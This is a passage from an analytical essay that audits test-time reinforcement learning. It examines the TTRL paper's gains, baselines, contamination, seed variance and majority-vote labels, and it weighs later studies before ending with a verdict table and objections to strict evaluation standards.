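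One training run is enough for the first claim because it concerns one finished model. The other claims are usually about a method, for which Xu and colleagues recommend at least three runs with different seeds, all scored on the same problems. Three runs can show that a method is unstable, but they are too few to measure a 2-point gain.

A claim that lacks some of the required evidence is unsupported, but not refuted. If the 95% interval for the gain on fresh problems runs from −6 to 8 points, the auditor can't tell whether the model improved, whereas an interval from −1 to 1 point would let the auditor conclude that it didn't improve noticeably.

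### The claim

Test-time reinforcement learning is a good example to audit because its developers make all four claims, and because other researchers have since tested it. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues trained models on the questions of a benchmark without the answers. The model writes 64 answers to each question, and the most common one becomes the label. The model then trains on 32 of its answers, with a reward for those that match the label. The researchers trained a separate copy of each model for each benchmark, with 10 passes over MATH-500, 30 over a set of AMC problems and 80 over AIME 2024. They then tested each copy on the same questions:

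| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7% to 15.8% | 28.6% to 48.9% | 32.7% to 73.0% | 24.9% to 26.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% to 40.2% | 35.6% to 68.1% | 46.7% to 83.4% | 29.1% to 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9% to 23.3% | 34.8% to 56.6% | 60.5% to 80.5% | 31.8% to 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% to 24.0% | 32.6% to 59.3% | 55.8% to 83.2% | 33.2% to 37.7% |
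| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6% to 10.0% | 23.3% to 32.3% | 48.6% to 63.7% | 30.8% to 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 26.9% to 46.7% | 57.8% to 69.1% | 82.3% to 89.3% | 48.1% to 53.0% |

Two models that already reasoned at length also improved on AIME 2024. Skywork-OR1-Math-7B rose from 66.7% to 75.0%, and Qwen3-8B with thinking enabled rose from 72.5% to 82.5%.

Zuo and colleagues conclude that the gains generalize and don't rely on overfitting. Their conference slides for *TTRL* include the heading "Not Overfitting to Test Data". They also write that the method enables "unbounded lifelong learning on large-scale datasets", the strongest of the four claims.

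### What they held out

Every score in the table above is a G_pool, because the models had practised on those questions. The evidence for generalization comes from a separate test with one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Zuo and colleagues trained it on one benchmark at a time, and its scores rose substantially on all the others.

The paper argues that overfitting would have lowered the scores on the other benchmarks, but the one-problem experiment showed that a model can overfit its pool and still improve elsewhere. Measuring how much of the gain is specific to the pool would take fresh problems from the same source, such as AMC problems outside the pool, and the paper has none. The transfer test also used only one answer per problem, which makes its AIME scores very noisy.

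### Contamination, and old problems only

Qwen2.5-Math-7B is an unfortunate choice for the only transfer test because, in the partial-prompt test, it completed many problems from MATH-500, AMC and AIME 2024 word for word. Training on one of these benchmarks could therefore make memorized answers to the others easier to retrieve. The same partial-prompt test found no sign of memorization on AIME 2025. That exam had already taken place when the paper came out, but Zuo and colleagues didn't report results on it.

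The Llama row is better evidence. That test detected almost no memorization of these problems in a related Llama model, and random rewards often had no effect on Llama models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still gained 15.1 points on MATH-500 and 9.0 on AMC, so memorization is unlikely to explain its improvement on the questions it practised on. Its gains are much smaller than Qwen2.5-Math-7B's, though, and the researchers didn't report a transfer test for it.

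### The baseline

The size of the gains depends heavily on the starting scores. Zuo and colleagues put the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 46.7% on MATH-500. Commenters on *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* list three other measurements of the same model, all between 63.6% and 64.8%. With a starting score of 64.3%, the gain is 19.1 points instead of 36.7. On AIME 2024, Hochlehnert and colleagues measured a starting score of 20.7%, compared with Zuo and colleagues' 12.9%. Using the higher score would reduce the gain from 27.3 to 19.5 points. These corrections are rough because better test conditions might also raise the trained model's score.

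The results by difficulty level suggest what went wrong with the baseline. Zuo and colleagues split MATH-500 into its five levels and trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on each one separately:

| Level | Accuracy | Average answer length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 25.9% to 71.2% | 2,339 to 624 |
| 2 | 33.0% to 76.2% | 2,125 to 614 |
| 3 | 36.3% to 76.3% | 2,121 to 672 |
| 4 | 32.5% to 58.7% | 1,775 to 784 |
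| 5 (hardest) | 22.3% to 39.2% | 1,751 to 985 |

Before training, the model scored barely higher on the easiest problems than on the hardest, and it wrote its longest answers to the easiest ones. A lack of mathematical ability wouldn't produce this pattern. The model probably kept writing after it had solved the problem, or repeated itself until it hit the 3,072-token limit. Zuo and colleagues attribute the smaller gains on hard problems to a lack of prior knowledge. That is probably also true, but it doesn't explain the low scores on easy ones.

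A reward for matching the majority also teaches the model to finish its answers, because an answer that the program can't read never matches. In the one-problem experiment, rewarding the same 1.5B model only for giving readable answers brought its MATH-500 score to 65.4%. Test-time reinforcement learning raised the model's score by 40.3 points, to 73.0%, so better formatting and finishing could account for most of that gain.

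They can't explain everything, at least for the 7B model. When the paper compares models using one answer per problem, the trained model does about as well on MATH-500 as Qwen's own instruction-tuned version (84.2% and 83.6%), but it leads by 14.5 points on AMC and by 26.6 on AIME 2024. Part of that lead may come from training on those questions. The two reasoning models were tested with a limit of 32,768 tokens, so cut-off answers are also less likely to explain their gains of 8.3 and 10.0 points. But those scores average only four answers per problem, so sampling noise alone gives each gain a standard error of about 4 points.

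### Seeds and selection

The paper reports no repeated training runs, but the *TTRL* code repository lists three for AIME 2024, made with a preview version of the code. With one answer per problem, they scored 43.3%, 43.3% and 46.7% (13, 13 and 14 of 30 problems). In the paper, the untrained 7B model scored 16.7% (5 problems) on the same measure. A lucky seed is therefore unlikely to explain the AIME result. Neither source reports repeated runs for the other models and benchmarks.

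Zuo and colleagues handled one kind of selection well. They describe choosing among a model's saved versions using signals that don't require correct answers, such as the entropy of its outputs and the share of its answers that agree. Someone with a batch of unanswered questions could do the same.

The settings are harder to judge. The sampling temperature varied between models, and the number of passes varied between benchmarks. The paper shows two failed attempts on AIME 2024 with unsuitable settings, but doesn't give the total number of settings tried or explain how the researchers chose among them. If they compared settings by accuracy on the test problems, the final scores are partly the result of selection. Entropy stayed high throughout both failed runs, so the researchers may have been able to reject those settings without looking at accuracy.

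### Does it beat its own labels?

One of the paper's main arguments is that the trained models surpass their training signal. On AMC, a majority vote over 1,024 answers from the untrained 7B model was right on 50.8% of problems, while the trained model got 68.1% with single answers. The vote score comes from *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, a 2026 follow-up that Zuo co-wrote with several of the same colleagues. (Their table is labelled AIME 2024, but its scores for the trained models match the AMC scores in the 2025 paper exactly.) They conclude that the training lets the model solve a broader range of problems.

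The comparison shows that the model did more than copy its first votes, but it doesn't show that the model can solve problems it couldn't solve before training. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 35% of the time. The majority vote is wrong, although the model could already solve the problem. To show that training expanded the range of problems the model can solve, the researchers would need to compare pass@k before and after training, and neither paper does.

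On AIME 2024, the trained model's score is also much closer to the accuracy of its initial majority answers. The 7B model's initial majority answers were right on 37% of the problems, and it scored 40.2% after training. Most of the gain from training could come from giving those majority answers every time.

Zuo and colleagues explain how training can work with so many wrong labels by pointing out that 92% of the individual rewards were still correct. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that most of them didn't match the wrong label, and so correctly earned nothing. This is true, but it makes the signal look better than it is, because when the label is wrong, every rewarded answer is wrong and any correct answer earns nothing. At the start of training, the label was wrong for about 19 of the 30 AIME problems.

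A third comparison is with training on the true answers to the test questions, which Zuo and colleagues treat as an upper bound. Their method came close to that bound on MATH-500, but many methods do well on this kind of benchmark. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that models trained on a benchmark's training problems score nearly as high as models trained on its test problems, and concluded that such benchmarks can't reliably separate methods. Even with random rewards, this model scored within 8 points of its result with true rewards on MATH-500.

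### What later studies found

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* is also the closest the *TTRL* team has come to a reply, and it withdraws the strongest claim. He, Zuo and colleagues argue that majority voting and similar rewards sharpen the model's existing preferences. In an idealized version of this training, each update multiplies the odds of the most common answer by a fixed factor. If that factor is 2, an answer that starts with 40% of the votes rises to 57%, then 73%, then 84%, whether or not it is correct.

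They trained Qwen3-1.7B on pools of problems of different sizes for 600 steps each. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more, the reward kept rising while the labels got worse. Even with the most stable settings they found, training on the full set of about 17,000 problems collapsed after around 1,000 steps. They conclude that such rewards can't scale indefinitely to create new abilities, and recommend using them on small sets of test questions instead.

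In one experiment, He, Zuo and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems that its majority vote had almost always gotten wrong before training. After step 100, none of the labels were right. The model's scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still went up. They take this as a sign that training on small sets is safe. The experiment also works as a negative control, because the model can't have learned how to solve problems from wrong labels. Better scores on other benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that majority voting taught the model any mathematics.

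Other researchers have looked at individual problems. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that most of the gains come from problems the model could already solve, that the model lost more problems than it truly learned, and that the damage was permanent once the vote settled on a wrong answer. It proposes tracking how dominant the leading answer is on each problem and how often it changes, neither of which requires true answers. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* reports a slightly more favourable result on AMC, where a small Qwen model lost some problems to wrong majorities but also solved some that its initial vote had missed, perhaps because related problems share reasoning steps.

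Several proposed replacements respond to the same weakness. Wu, Tan and colleagues observe in *Beyond Majority Voting* that correct solutions to complex tasks are often in the minority. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a tool to check answers before they count. In *TTVS*, Bai, Li and colleagues generate variations of the questions because they think a fixed set risks "overfitting to textual patterns".

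Attempts to repeat the training with other models have produced smaller gains. With the majority-vote reward, Gkountouras and colleagues' model gained only about 4 points on its AMC pool. Xu and colleagues trained on separate problems, and one of their three majority-vote runs lowered AIME accuracy. Those three runs trained the model to imitate the answers that won the vote and discarded the others, whereas the original method also makes the losing answers less likely. Xu and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs all collapsed, but they trained only a small set of added weights and used a different training service. These results show that the method is fragile outside its original setting, but they don't contradict the scores Zuo and colleagues obtained in that setting.

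### The verdict

| Part of the claim | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Practising on unlabelled test questions raises accuracy on them | Stands | It worked for Llama as well as Qwen, and three AIME runs agreed |
| The gains are as large as reported | Unsupported | The untrained Qwen models scored far higher in other tests |
| The gains generalize to other benchmarks | Stands for the scores of one model | Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on every benchmark tested |
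| The model became better at mathematics | Cannot be decided | No newer problems, and no control for format or memory |
| The model solves problems it couldn't solve before | Cannot be decided | No pass@k before and after training |
| The method allows unlimited improvement | Contradicted | Larger pools and longer training led to collapse |

Answering the two open questions would take modest resources. The public code includes a script that repeats the AIME 2024 training on eight GPUs. An auditor could run it with three seeds, then test the untrained and trained models on AIME 2025 and 2026 with at least 128 answers per problem and a generous token limit. A fourth run with a format-only reward would show how much of any gain depends on the votes.

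### Objections to strict standards

Small research groups may not be able to afford all this. Xu and colleagues priced a control for each of the seven errors they found. Three cost nothing because they only reanalyse existing results. The other four cost $2 for a larger refusal test, $27 for evaluating the frozen model, $88 for a larger set of problems and $282 for more training seeds, about $400 in total.

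Those prices are for short training runs on an 8B model. For a large model, training with two extra seeds triples the bill, and no reanalysis can replace those runs. A developer who can't afford them can still meet the requirements in a limited form by claiming only that this particular model improved. Other compromises are also reasonable if developers disclose them. For example, Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend 30 evaluation runs on sets as small as AIME, but used ten in their own retests to save computation.

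A strict test will miss some small real gains. If a change truly adds 2 points and the standard error is also 2 points, an ordinary significance test will detect the gain only about 17% of the time. A developer who drops every change that fails the test will therefore discard many useful ones.

The solution is to report the interval and not treat an uncertain gain as zero. Auditors should also distinguish a wrong claim from one with insufficient evidence. A reader of the post on incorrect baselines first thought it showed that the criticized papers were wrong, then decided it showed only that their evidence was insufficient. Developers can keep several promising changes and test them together. If five 2-point gains add up to 10 points, the same test will almost certainly detect the total. When a change requires few resources and is easy to undo, a developer may sensibly act on weaker evidence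 than a published claim needs.

Large laboratories rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can't search it for benchmark problems. Outsiders can still test the model on problems written after its training cutoff. A laboratory can also run the search itself and publish the number of matches, although outsiders would have to trust the result.

Wei (2026) suggests a more ambitious approach, in which developers add some test problems to the training data at known rates so that they can correct the inflated scores. Only the developer can do this, and it must be done before training. The correction may also be too small if it is calculated by comparing the added problems with the rest of the benchmark, because scores on the other problems can become inflated too, as they did on MuSR. For models that already exist, some questions about contamination will stay unanswered, and developers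 should limit their claims to results on new problems.

**Fitting the test problems may be the purpose.** Somebody with 500 unsolved problems wants answers to those 500 and has no reason to care whether the model improves on others, so the first column of the table requires no held-out prompts. For this use, the fair comparison is with other ways of using the same computation on the same questions. Test-time reinforcement learning does well here. It draws 1,920 answers to each AMC problem (30 passes of 64 answers) and beats a majority vote over 1,024 answers by 17 points.

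But the user also needs to know which answers to trust, and the training makes this harder. Before training, 95% agreement on one problem and 40% on another suggests that the first answer is more likely to be right. Training pushes agreement towards 100% on both, even when the answer is wrong, as it did with the 32 problems chosen for their wrong votes. Users should save the original vote shares and check a sample of the final answers by other means. Developers who report such a score under a benchmark's name should say that the model practised on the test questions, because most of the scores it will be compared with come from models that were not supposed to have seen those questions.
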